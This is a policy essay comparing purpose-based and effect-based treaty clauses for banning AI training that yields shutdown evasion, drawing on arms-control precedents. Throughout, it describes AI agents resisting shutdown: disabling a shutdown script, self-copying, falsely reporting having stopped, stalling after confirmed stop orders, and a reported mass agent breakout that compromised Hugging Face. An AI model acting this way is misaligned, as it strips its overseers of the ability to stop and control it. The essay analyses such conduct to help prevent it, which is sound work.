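# Banning AI training for shutdown evasion: purpose-based and effect-based treaty wording

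## Shutdown evasion, agentic training and the two ways of wording a ban

Shutdown evasion, which some researchers call shutdown resistance, is conduct by an AI system that prevents, delays or undoes its shutdown by the people responsible for it. Governments that want to outlaw it by treaty must decide early whether to ban training that has evasion as its purpose or to ban the production of systems that evade shutdown, whatever the developer intended. The choice matters because a developer may produce such a system without meaning to.

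In a hypothetical case, an operator gives ten programming tasks to a coding agent, an AI model that can run commands and edit files on a computer, and leaves it to work. After the third task, the agent receives notice that a script will soon switch it off. It replaces the script's shutdown command with a line that does nothing, then starts the fourth task. Nobody asked for that edit, and perhaps nobody at the company that trained the model had ever considered the possibility. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts an experiment in which leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their assigned work.

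### What counts as shutdown evasion

Editing the script disables the mechanism itself. An agent can also evade shutdown by copying itself to a machine outside the operator's control, so that a duplicate keeps running after the original is switched off. It can also deceive the operator, for instance by falsely reporting that it has already stopped. Stalling is easier to overlook. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into half-finished programming sessions and let the agents check a digital signature to confirm that an order was genuine. The model Kimi K3 confirmed one such order but postponed the shutdown anyway, on the ground that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. On two of the three sets of tasks, most of the agents that failed to stop issued the next command without announcing a refusal.

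Whether a model can delay a shutdown by ignoring the order depends on the software that runs it. Perez, a law professor, points out that a model only produces output, and a separate, conventional program turns that output into action. If that program ends the process when the operator orders it to, the model shuts down on time even if it ignores the order. But if the program waits for the model to send a stop signal, the model can keep the agent running by not sending one.

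Philosophers draw roughly the same boundary. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the existing arguments show a catastrophic danger. He describes the problem as designing agents that shut down on request in given circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. On this account, an agent that influences its operator so that the request never comes is evading shutdown as much as one that edits the script. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would pass the test they built. The phrase "in given circumstances" also matters. Perez describes process plants in which an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators must shut them down in a set order. An agent that follows such a sequence takes longer to stop, but it is stopping in the way its operators chose.

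Some neighbouring behaviour falls outside the term. A program that hangs and no longer responds to its operator is broken, as ordinary software often is. An agent that ignores a forged stop order is not evading anything, because the people responsible for it sent no order. (Obeying a forgery is a fault of its own: when Biyani and colleagues hid fake orders in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32.)

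Whether arguing against a shutdown counts as evasion is harder to decide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a wider category, "shutdown avoidance", which includes objecting on practical-sounding grounds such as sunk cost or the risks of transition. Such objections may well be a bad sign in a model. But an operator who hears one can still shut the model down, and a ban that covered objections would also cover an agent that truthfully warned of a half-finished database migration. The line falls at deception, so an agent that made up the migration would be evading shutdown.

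Escape from a test environment may or may not count as shutdown evasion. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and that 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators thought the attack had mainly to do with how the agents' automated scorer worked. Perez treats the episode as evidence that agents now act against the mechanisms meant to contain or stop them. On this account, though, the agents broke through containment, which is different from resisting a shutdown. The same break-out would have been shutdown evasion if they had moved themselves out of reach of a pending shutdown.

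Self-preservation is a broader term than shutdown evasion. It means acting to keep oneself running or unmodified, so it also includes resistance to retraining. Both terms describe behaviour and do not imply that a model fears anything.

### How developers train an agent

Developers train current models through deep learning rather than writing out their behaviour as a list of rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in deep learning, a model learns from data. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights, to improve its performance.

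Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to produce a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples that the developer has chosen for some purpose. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In agentic reinforcement learning, the output is a whole course of action. The model takes many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, and the reward depends on the outcome, such as how many of its solutions to programming tasks pass the tests.

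The developer's aims shape training through the data it selects, the rule by which it awards reward, and the instructions it gives the model, but they do not directly determine the steps the model takes between the instruction and the reward. Suppose the coding agent earns one point per finished task, and a shutdown script sometimes interrupts it during training. It scores three points in a run where it leaves the script alone and ten in a run where it happens to edit the script. The algorithm strengthens the actions that led to the ten points, including the edit, even though the developer rewarded only finished tasks. Researchers call the edit instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour that a system adopts because it helps to reach some other goal, not because anyone rewarded or requested it.

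A careful developer could change the sum by subtracting, say, twenty points whenever the agent touches the script, but this works only for forms of evasion that the developer thought of and the scorer detects. The arithmetic also shows only that such a result is possible. Thorstad objects to inferring that a system will try to stay on just because staying on is useful, since a model may also have goals, such as respect for people's preferences, that give it reason not to. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces the behaviour.

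### The two clauses and their parts

The purpose clause reads:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent training aimed at making an AI system evade shutdown.

The effect clause reads:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent the production of AI systems that evade shutdown.

Both clauses are examples drafted to isolate the choice between purpose and effect. Neither is quoted from an existing instrument or contained in any treaty in force. The coding agent's developer does not violate the purpose clause, because it was training the agent to finish tasks, not to evade shutdown. The effect clause forbids the agent regardless of what its developer intended.

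Existing laws that address stopping an AI system mostly regulate the off-switch. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. Rules of this kind do not regulate how the system is trained.

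The verbs "prohibit and prevent" have a precedent in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text against the development of superintelligent AI whose drafters say they are not policymakers. The subject of these verbs is "each Party", which means a state. A treaty of this sort binds companies only indirectly, through the state's legislation, licences and inspections. In the draft's article on training, for instance, each Party agrees not to conduct training runs above a certain size and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them.

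The specimen clauses contain no separate promise by the state to refrain from the forbidden training itself, but such a duty would probably follow anyway. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) faced a similar gap in the Genocide Convention when Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the court thought it paradoxical that a state should have a duty to prevent genocide and yet be free to commit it. By the same logic, a government laboratory could not do what the government must forbid others to do. The government also could not use the laboratory's disobedience as a defence. Under Article 7 of the rules on state responsibility, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *International Law Commission Report*, the conduct of a state organ acting in that capacity is the state's own even when it contravenes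 instructions. A private developer's conduct is normally the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Otherwise, the state answers for its own failure to act, since a wrongful act may consist of an omission, according to the United Nations copy of the commission's draft commentary.

The purpose clause forbids a kind of training and the effect clause forbids a kind of production, and the two terms do not cover the same people. The draft treaty's *Article II* defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On that definition, an operator who only instructs a finished model to protect itself has not trained anything. "Production" may reach further. Companies often build a system around a model, with tools, memory and software that lets it plan, and a model that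 shuts down when told to in one such system may not do so in another. A firm that assembled a system that evades shutdown could count as its producer even if it never adjusted the model's weights.

The mental element of a rule is what the actor must have intended, known or disregarded. In the purpose clause, the words "aimed at" supply it. Genocide is a far graver matter, but it shows how much such an element can narrow a rule. The ICJ found overwhelming evidence of mass killings across Bosnia, mostly of Bosnian Muslims, but it found the required intent to destroy the group as such only in the massacre at Srebrenica. The other killings may have been other crimes, but they were therefore not genocide under the Convention. The effect clause has no mental element on its face. Drafters can also choose something in between, such as a foreseeability clause, which would cover training whose purpose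 or reasonably foreseeable result is a system that evades shutdown. Or they can keep a forbidden aim but presume it, as the draft's Article II does by counting unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

The purpose clause does not require the result that the rule is meant to prevent, so a developer who tried to train an evading system and failed would still have broken it. Under the effect clause, only the result matters, so its scope depends on what it means for a system to "evade shutdown". One evasion in a thousand runs might be enough, or the words might require a disposition, meaning what a model tends to do under stated conditions rather than what it is able to do. The conditions make a large difference. Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9 per cent of stop orders on one set of programming tasks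 and 11.7 per cent on another.

The specimens contain no exceptions, though a real treaty would almost certainly need some. The draft lets an international agency authorise exceptions to the treaty's limits by a two-thirds vote of the agency's council, for purposes that include safety evaluations and medical technology. An obvious candidate for an exception is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ repeated the general rule that a treaty's terms take their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. So a state could not easily escape the effect clause by using its own definition of "evade".

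### What a state must do, and when it is in breach

How much a state must achieve to "prevent" something depends on whether it has an obligation of conduct, which requires proper care, or an obligation of result, which requires a particular outcome. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, illustrates both with examples from the ICJ's climate opinion. Co-operating to develop cleaner technology is an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches by failing to use all the means at its disposal. Adopting national policies is an obligation of result, which a state meets only by adopting them.

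In the Bosnian case the ICJ treated the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct. A state need not succeed, but it must use all means reasonably available to it, and it breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power. The court also held that a state can breach this duty only if genocide actually takes place, which fits oddly with the word "conduct".

A court that applied that reading to AI would split each specimen clause in two. "Prohibit" would require a result, a law against what the clause bans, while "prevent" would require diligence, such as inspecting developers and requiring tests before release. So even under the effect clause, a state would not be in breach merely because a company on its territory had produced an evading agent. The other parties would have to examine what the state had done to stop it. A drafter who wants a guarantee has to make each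 state answerable for every such system produced within its jurisdiction, whatever precautions the state took.

The choice between a purpose clause and an effect clause is independent of the choice between an obligation of conduct and an obligation of result. The first determines what developers may not do, and the second determines how hard the state must work to stop them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, gives the distinction between conduct and result a modest role, saying that it can help to establish when a breach has occurred but is not exclusive.

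A breach by a state also differs from a crime by a person. The ICJ held that a state's responsibility under the Genocide Convention is not criminal and does not depend on any individual being convicted first. In its judgment on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men in July 1995, the court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it. It still found Serbia in breach of the duty to prevent the genocide, because the authorities in Belgrade had influence over those forces, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing.

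A state could therefore violate either specimen clause even if no engineer had committed an offence, most simply by never passing the law. An engineer could also go to prison for secretly training an evading agent in a country that had not breached the treaty, because it had legislated and inspected diligently. National criminal law need not copy the treaty's mental element. A country that had signed the effect clause could withdraw the licence of any developer whose system evaded shutdown, but imprison only those who intended the evasion.

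## The case for banning training by its purpose

An agent that maintains servers must be able to stop and restart processes, edit start-up scripts and move work from a failing machine to a healthy one. An agent that evades shutdown uses the same skills, and a developer could use the same practice tasks to train either one. The case for a purpose clause starts from this overlap. If the skills and exercises look alike, the clearest difference between lawful and unlawful training is what the developer is trying to make, so the ban should depend on that aim.

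The argument works well against a ban on dangerous skills but less well against the effect clause, at least if "evade shutdown" refers to a disposition. An agent can know how to disable a shutdown script and still not disable its own. The argument does still apply to training methods. Developers commonly reward agents for persisting through errors and interruptions, and a rule that held developers responsible for every result of that training would make ordinary work legally risky.

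Governments also prefer promises they know they can keep. Under the purpose clause, a government complies if it orders its laboratories not to train for evasion and they obey. It could breach the effect clause even if a laboratory trained carefully and tested the model thousands of times, since the model might still evade shutdown in a setting nobody had tried, and the laboratory might not learn this until a year later. The difference matters less to the state when private developers do the training, because the state would usually owe only diligence, but the companies would face the same uncertainty under national law.

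Another argument for banning training by its purpose is that intent affects blame. An engineer who sets out to build an agent that defies its operators deserves more blame than one whose agent turned out that way despite precautions, and prison is hard to justify for someone who did not choose to do wrong. This is a strong reason to require intent for a criminal offence but a weaker reason to write intent into the treaty, because a state can outlaw a product altogether and still imprison only the people who meant to make it.

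A purpose clause also lets an inspector who finds a plan to reward evasion stop the project before there is a model to test. A developer breaches the effect clause only once its system can evade shutdown, and by then someone may have copied the weights. But the purpose clause has this advantage only if the developer has the forbidden aim and has left evidence of it.

### Purpose in the biological and chemical weapons treaties

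Arms-control lawyers have long dealt with materials that have both peaceful and hostile uses. The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban covers only types and quantities of biological agents that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty has no list of forbidden germs, and a vaccine maker may therefore keep a deadly bacterium that a weapons programme may not. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion.

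The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the criterion in more detail. Article II defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

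Chlorine shows how the parts work together. It disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The exception covers a waterworks that holds enough chlorine for its customers, but not a ministry that claims to be treating water while holding many times what its waterworks could use. Because of the quantity test, inspectors do not have to take a stated purpose on trust.

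A similar test for AI would compare a developer's stated aim with its training records. "Types" might mean what the training rewards and what situations it contains, and "quantities" might mean the size of the model and the number of training runs. If a laboratory says it is building a model organism to study shutdown evasion, rewarding evasion in one small, isolated model fits that aim, but rewarding it for months in its main commercial model does not.

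Because the specimen purpose clause has no exceptions, it forbids even the honest laboratory's work, although the further aim of that work is protection. The chemical treaty avoids this problem by listing permitted purposes. Under that treaty, a lawful purpose excuses something that would otherwise be a weapon, whereas under the specimen clause, training is lawful unless it has an unlawful purpose. Doubtful cases therefore favour the inspector under the chemical wording and the developer under the specimen wording.

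The comparison with chemical weapons fails on measurement. Inspectors can weigh a stock of chemicals and ask what it is for, but they could learn little about evasion by measuring what goes into AI training. A developer that rewards its agent for finishing tasks needs much the same data, computing power and rewards whether or not the agent learns to evade shutdown. Small quantities are also less reassuring in AI, because anyone who obtains the weights of a model organism can run as many copies as their computers can handle, while a gram of nerve agent remains a gram.

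A less well-known provision of the chemical treaty comes closer to the problem of unintended evasion. Factories sometimes make a dangerous chemical as an unwanted by-product of something useful. Article II does not treat such a factory as a chemical weapons production facility if the by-product is unavoidable, makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product, and the factory is subject to declaration and inspection. An AI treaty could similarly tolerate a little unintended evasion if it is disclosed. But a model's rate of evasion can vary with the task. Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate differed more than tenfold between two sets of programming tasks, and it would pass a 3 per cent limit on one set and fail it on the other.

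### Blinding lasers and the incidental effect

Unlike the chemical and biological treaties, which deal with materials, the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons deals with devices. Its negotiators argued at length about what it means to design a device for a purpose. They wanted to outlaw lasers for blinding soldiers but still allow the lasers armies already used to measure distances and mark targets, which could blind people by accident. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban, gives an insider's account of the talks in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

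Sweden's 1994 proposal covered the use of lasers against people "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight, which is close to a foreseeability clause. The ICRC proposed dropping intention and foreseeability and forbidding blinding as a method of warfare. Neither text was adopted. Britain objected to a later draft, arguing that it would have to restrict the normal use of lasers to rule out every chance of blindness, and that this would make other weapons less accurate. Britain and the United States also worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany's delegation replied that the conference should worry about potential victims of blinding, not potential war criminals.

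The American change of position on blinding lasers is the best evidence that governments will accept a purpose rule where they reject a broader one. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the US delegate, Michael Matheson, opposed any protocol in January 1995, saying that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed the humanitarian gains. In September the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, announced a prohibition on lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and the United States proposed that wording to the conference. Pressure from campaigners and Congress also contributed. Doswald-Beck reports that Human Rights Watch had published a report on American laser programmes in May, and that 51 senators and members of Congress had written to Perry in July in support of a ban.

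The final Article 1 forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether as their only combat function or one of several. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers, including training their forces. Article 3 exempts blinding that is "an incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* record lists 109 parties.

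Applied to AI, this scheme would forbid training for evasion, excuse evasion that arises as a side effect of other training, and require precautions against that side effect. The protocol also shows that states can adopt a purpose-based rule before the harm occurs. Doswald-Beck calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield.

Her discussion of binoculars helps show the limits of the word "incidental." Article 3 mentions lasers used against optical equipment. If a soldier aims a laser at an electronic sight and the beam happens to catch someone standing nearby, the blindness is incidental. But a laser passes through binoculars without affecting them and blinds the person holding them, so she argues that the blindness is deliberate and direct, even if the soldier's orders mentioned only equipment. A similar case could arise in AI training. If an agent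 can earn its reward in an exercise only by disabling a shutdown script, its developer cannot plausibly call the evasion incidental to finishing the task.

The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent than it seems, though, for two reasons. First, an engineer who chooses a laser's power and wavelength largely determines what its beam will do to an eye, but a developer who chooses a reward does not determine which steps the agent will learn. When a range-finder blinds someone, it is also usually because of how a soldier pointed it that day, whereas an agent that has learned to evade shutdown has that tendency with every customer. Second, the laser protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The final text bans only use and transfer. Training an AI model is closer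 to making a weapon than to firing one, so a purpose clause on training would cover the stage that the laser negotiators left out.

### How much purpose is enough

The specimen clause covers training "aimed at" evasion, but it does not say whether evasion must be the developer's only aim, its main aim or one of its aims. For example, a hypothetical company sells a coding agent that works overnight, and its customers complain that maintenance scripts keep stopping the agent at three in the morning. In the next round of training, the company rewards the agent for carrying on after a stop order, because its managers want fewer complaints and more sales.

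If the treaty banned only training whose sole purpose was shutdown evasion, the ban would not cover the company, because it wanted sales. It would not cover almost anyone else either, since hardly anyone would train a model to evade shutdown for its own sake. A Texas statute in force since 1 January 2026 has this weakness. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that the provision does not forbid intending such harm unless the harm is the only reason for creating or adopting the system.

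Drafters can make a sole-purpose test harder to dodge by defining it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or help for the "exclusive purpose" of coordinating delays or limits on AI to reduce security risks. The amendment, which Representative Latta of Ohio offered in June 2026, defines the phrase so that other purposes may account for "not more than an insubstantial part" of how the companies use what they exchange. An exchange with a token second purpose therefore still meets the test. The definition also depends on use, which outsiders can examine, and a company that claims the exemption must prove that it qualifies.

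In Latta's amendment, a strict reading of "exclusive" keeps the exemption small, so more conduct remains illegal. If this definition were moved into a ban on AI training, the same reading would narrow the ban itself and make more conduct legal. The overnight-agent company would still fall outside the ban, because most of its training teaches programming and only a small part teaches the agent to keep working after a stop order.

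A primary-purpose test would depend on which aim mattered most. The United Kingdom preferred this approach for lasers, but an American device shows its weakness. The manufacturer of the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle, said its "primary objective" was to detect and jam enemy optical systems. It could also blind people permanently at up to a kilometre, and Doswald-Beck writes that its users were not barred from using it that way. On the manufacturer's description, the device would have passed a primary-purpose test. The overnight-agent company would pass too, because evasion ranked below sales among its aims. Governments sometimes go further than a treaty's wording requires, and the Pentagon cancelled the laser system during the conference.

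If one purpose among several is enough, the company breaks the rule, because it wanted the agent to keep running after a stop order, even if only as a means to something else. A narrower purpose clause would catch very little. The same "one purpose among several" test would have caught a laser that the Chinese company Norinco offered at an arms fair in 1995, whose sales leaflet described injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as "one of its major applications".

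Drafters who want this meaning should write it out, because "aimed at" is as open to argument as "specifically designed" was in the laser talks. The American delegation said that "specifically designed" covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions, while the French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively". The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and the negotiators added the phrase about sole and other combat functions.

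Knowing that training will lead to evasion is different from aiming at it. Suppose that the company had rewarded only finished tasks, but its tests showed that the agent would disable the maintenance script in about one interrupted run in twenty. The managers would prefer that it didn't, but they continue training. In ordinary speech they are not aiming at evasion, any more than a dentist who knows that an injection will hurt is aiming at pain. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code likewise separates acting purposely from acting knowingly, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court counts a person as intending a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A clause that used "intended" could therefore cover some cases of knowledge that "aimed at" would not. To be sure of covering them, a drafter would have to add words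 like Sweden's "expected result", and the clause would then no longer be purely about purpose.

### Purpose wording in AI law

Legislators have used purpose or intent wording for AI in only a few places, and the examples here do not concern shutdown. The closest wording is in another part of the Texas law. The engrossed version forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. This wording does not cover a developer whose chatbot encourages a user's self-harm by accident. The ban applies to ordinary businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out.

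A Tennessee bill came closer to the specimen clause because it dealt with training. As introduced in December 2025, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of several things, including encouraging suicide and simulating a human being in appearance, voice or other mannerisms. The National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise core features of nearly every major chatbot. A mental element therefore does not prevent a ban from being overbroad if developers knowingly and lawfully build the forbidden behaviour every day. The version the governor signed in May 2026 called for a report by the end of January 2027, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Another tracker, Ungovr, describes the outcome as a retreat from sweeping regulation to a study.

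Most American proposals that address shutdown would apply regardless of what the developer was trying to achieve. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a banned system by what it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit", and lists subverting shutdown commands among the capabilities that a new federal agency would ensure are removed. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes the bill. The Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

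Even the Latta amendment applies a purpose test only to the companies' cooperation. It describes the risks that justify this cooperation in terms of what AI might do. One of those risks is that an AI system substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to disable or terminate it. The drafters evidently found purpose a natural test for people's conduct but unnecessary for describing a dangerous machine.

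### When nobody aimed at evasion

The main objection to the purpose clause is that an agent may learn to evade shutdown even if nobody wanted it to. If ordinary training often has this result, a purpose clause would ban only the rarer, more obvious route to a dangerous system.

One reply is that an investigator can infer a developer's purpose from what it rewarded, what data it chose and which version of the model it kept, just as a chemical inspector compares a stock with its stated use. This works well against a company that trains for evasion and labels the work "robustness". It also keeps the ordinary meaning of "aimed at", because the investigator is still looking for a real aim, though through indirect evidence.

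Inferring a developer's purpose helps only if the developer was aiming at shutdown evasion. If a coding agent learned to edit its shutdown script because that let it finish more tasks, the training records would show a reward for finished tasks, which is what the developer said it wanted. An investigator who inferred the purpose from the evasion alone would in practice be applying the effect clause.

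Another reply is based on what the developer does after discovering the evasion. If the evasion arises by accident in the first month of training, tests reveal it, and the company continues for a second month with the same rewards, the company has made a choice, and the argument from fault now counts against it. International law has a rough parallel. In 1980 the ICJ held that Iran had made the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran an act of the state by approving it and deciding to continue it, although the militants had not originally seized the building on the state's behalf. The ruling supports the idea that someone can become responsible for an event they did not start, but it concerned whose act the occupation was, not what anyone had aimed at when it began.

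Whether continuing amounts to purpose depends on why the company continued. Suppose it compares two versions of its agent, sees that one finishes more tasks because it disables stop scripts, and picks that version for this reason. The company now wants the evasion, at least as a means, and "aimed at" describes its training naturally. A company that continues because a repair would be slow or expensive is a harder case. It knows about the evasion and tolerates it, but would be just as happy without it, so saying that its training is aimed at evasion stretches the phrase well beyond ordinary use. The phrase fits even less well when a company continues while working on a repair, since it is trying to remove the evasion.

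A treaty can give a phrase a special meaning if the parties make clear that they want one. They could agree that "aimed at" includes continuing to train, without an effective correction, after learning that the system evades shutdown. The rule would then cover the indifferent company, but it would lose some of the certainty that attracted governments to purpose wording, because they would have to argue about when a developer knew enough and which corrections were good enough. Developers would also have a reason not to test their agents with stop orders, since the extended definition would apply only to those who learned of the evasion. The definition would therefore work only alongside a duty to test.

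## The case for banning models that evade shutdown, whatever the aim

Suppose two laboratories train agents with identical weights. One laboratory rewarded its agent for disabling shutdown scripts. The other rewarded only finished tasks and got the same agent by accident. The purpose clause forbids only the first laboratory's training, although a power company would have the same trouble switching off either agent. Supporters of an effect clause argue that the rule should depend on what the model does, because a developer's good intentions do not reduce the danger.

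Also, a customer or thief who copies a model's weights gets its behaviour but not the design documents that might show its developer's intentions. A government worried about a model built abroad can run it and see whether it shuts down when told to, but may never learn what the developer wanted.

An effect clause also covers accidents, which a purpose clause could cover only by stretching the phrase "aimed at". It applies to any company that produces an agent that evades shutdown, whether the company knew about the evasion and did not care or never found out. The drawback is that a developer who took every known precaution is in breach along with one who took none. That is less harsh than it sounds if the consequence is an order to withdraw or retrain the model. Similarly, a dairy has to recall contaminated milk even if nobody there was careless, but the recall does not send anyone to prison.

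Banning models that evade shutdown, whatever the aim, would also make developers answer for the result of their training, which gives them a reason to choose a safer method or to train less. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared a rule that makes people pay only for harm they carelessly cause with strict liability, which makes them pay for all the harm they cause. Only strict liability gives people who already take the required precautions a further reason to cut back on a dangerous activity. Similarly, a developer who only had to show due care could run the required tests and then do as much risky training as it liked.

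But this incentive can backfire. A company that expects no outside inspection would do better not to test, because its own test could prove the breach. A purpose clause extended to known evasion has the same problem. Drafters can avoid it by treating "production" as complete only when the model leaves its test environment, so that a laboratory that finds the evasion earlier can repair the defect without breaching the ban. They should count use inside the company as leaving, since the OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 had not been sold to anyone.

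Inspectors also don't have to establish motive under the effect clause. A large developer may have one engineer who wrote the reward rule, another who built the exercises and a manager who picked the final version because it sold well. A purpose clause requires somebody to decide whose aim was the company's. Inspectors can check compliance with an effect clause by testing the model, though the parties must first agree on the tests.

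### The nuclear test ban and peaceful explosions

States have written bans of this kind before. Under Article I of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, each party gives up nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". It must also "prohibit and prevent" such explosions by anyone else in the places it governs or controls. The words "any other nuclear explosion" cover explosions that have nothing to do with weapons.

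Peaceful nuclear explosions were once common. The Soviet Union used them to dig reservoirs and put out burning gas wells, and the United States tried them for releasing natural gas from rock. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful nuclear explosion. But a state can learn much of what it would learn from a weapons test by setting off a peaceful device, and other states cannot tell the two apart from a distance. China argued for an exception during the negotiations and dropped the demand in 1996. The treaty still lets a later conference of the parties consider permitting peaceful explosions, but only by consensus and through an amendment.

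A laboratory might train an agent to keep running after a stop order and call this "robustness", just as a government might test a bomb and call it excavation. If a ban has no exception for good purposes, neither can avoid it by relabelling the activity.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which is in force, uses almost the same phrase to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments have therefore accepted a rule that disregards purpose, at least for explosions they were prepared to give up.

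The nuclear test ban is an incomplete precedent for AI. It shows that states will agree to ban explosions whatever their purpose, but nobody carries out a nuclear explosion by mistake while trying to do something else. The ban therefore does not show that states will accept responsibility for an explosion nobody meant to cause, and unintended evasion is the case that matters most here.

The test ban also shows that parties can dispute which effects a treaty covers even when purpose is irrelevant. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". The United States interprets it as banning any explosion with a nuclear yield, however small, and has accused Russia of experiments that violate that standard. Parties to an effect-based clause would probably have similar disputes over minor cases, such as an agent that finishes writing a file before it stops.

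### Vehicle mines that a person can set off

Landmine law offers a closer parallel to the problem of unintended results. In 1996, states revised a protocol on mines and defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. Campaigners objected that a government could keep a mine that killed pedestrians by saying it was designed mainly for another purpose. Several governments answered that "primarily" was meant only to exempt anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when a soldier tries to lift them.

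The Mine Ban Treaty, adopted the next year and in force since 1999, dropped "primarily". It covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A separate sentence deals with the anti-tank problem by providing that a vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. The treaty also bans parties from developing or producing the mines it covers, a stage that the negotiators on blinding lasers left out.

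The word "designed" stayed in the treaty, and the argument over it continued. Some anti-vehicle mines have a tripwire, a tilt rod or a very sensitive pressure plate. They are meant to destroy vehicles, but a person on foot can also set them off. The ICRC, campaigners and many parties to the treaty hold that the way these mines work makes them anti-personnel mines, whatever their makers call them. Other governments, including Britain's, have taken the view that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all.

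Like the mine with the tripwire, the coding agent that edits its shutdown script was built for one purpose but does something else when a certain event occurs. If the treaty banned "systems designed to evade shutdown", the agent's developer would make the same argument as the governments that kept their vehicle mines, that it was designed for something else, in this case finishing programming tasks. The specimen effect clause avoids this by not mentioning design. Adding a word about design for the sake of elegance would restore most of the purpose clause.

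Mines are easier to examine than models, though, because a model has no part that corresponds to a mine's fuse. An engineer can test a fuse on a bench to measure how much force sets it off, and other mines from the same production line should behave in much the same way.

### Red lines and the termination principle

Recent proposals on AI also tend to describe the forbidden system and say little about its maker's aims. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of possible limits include a "termination principle", which would prohibit developing AI systems that cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost.

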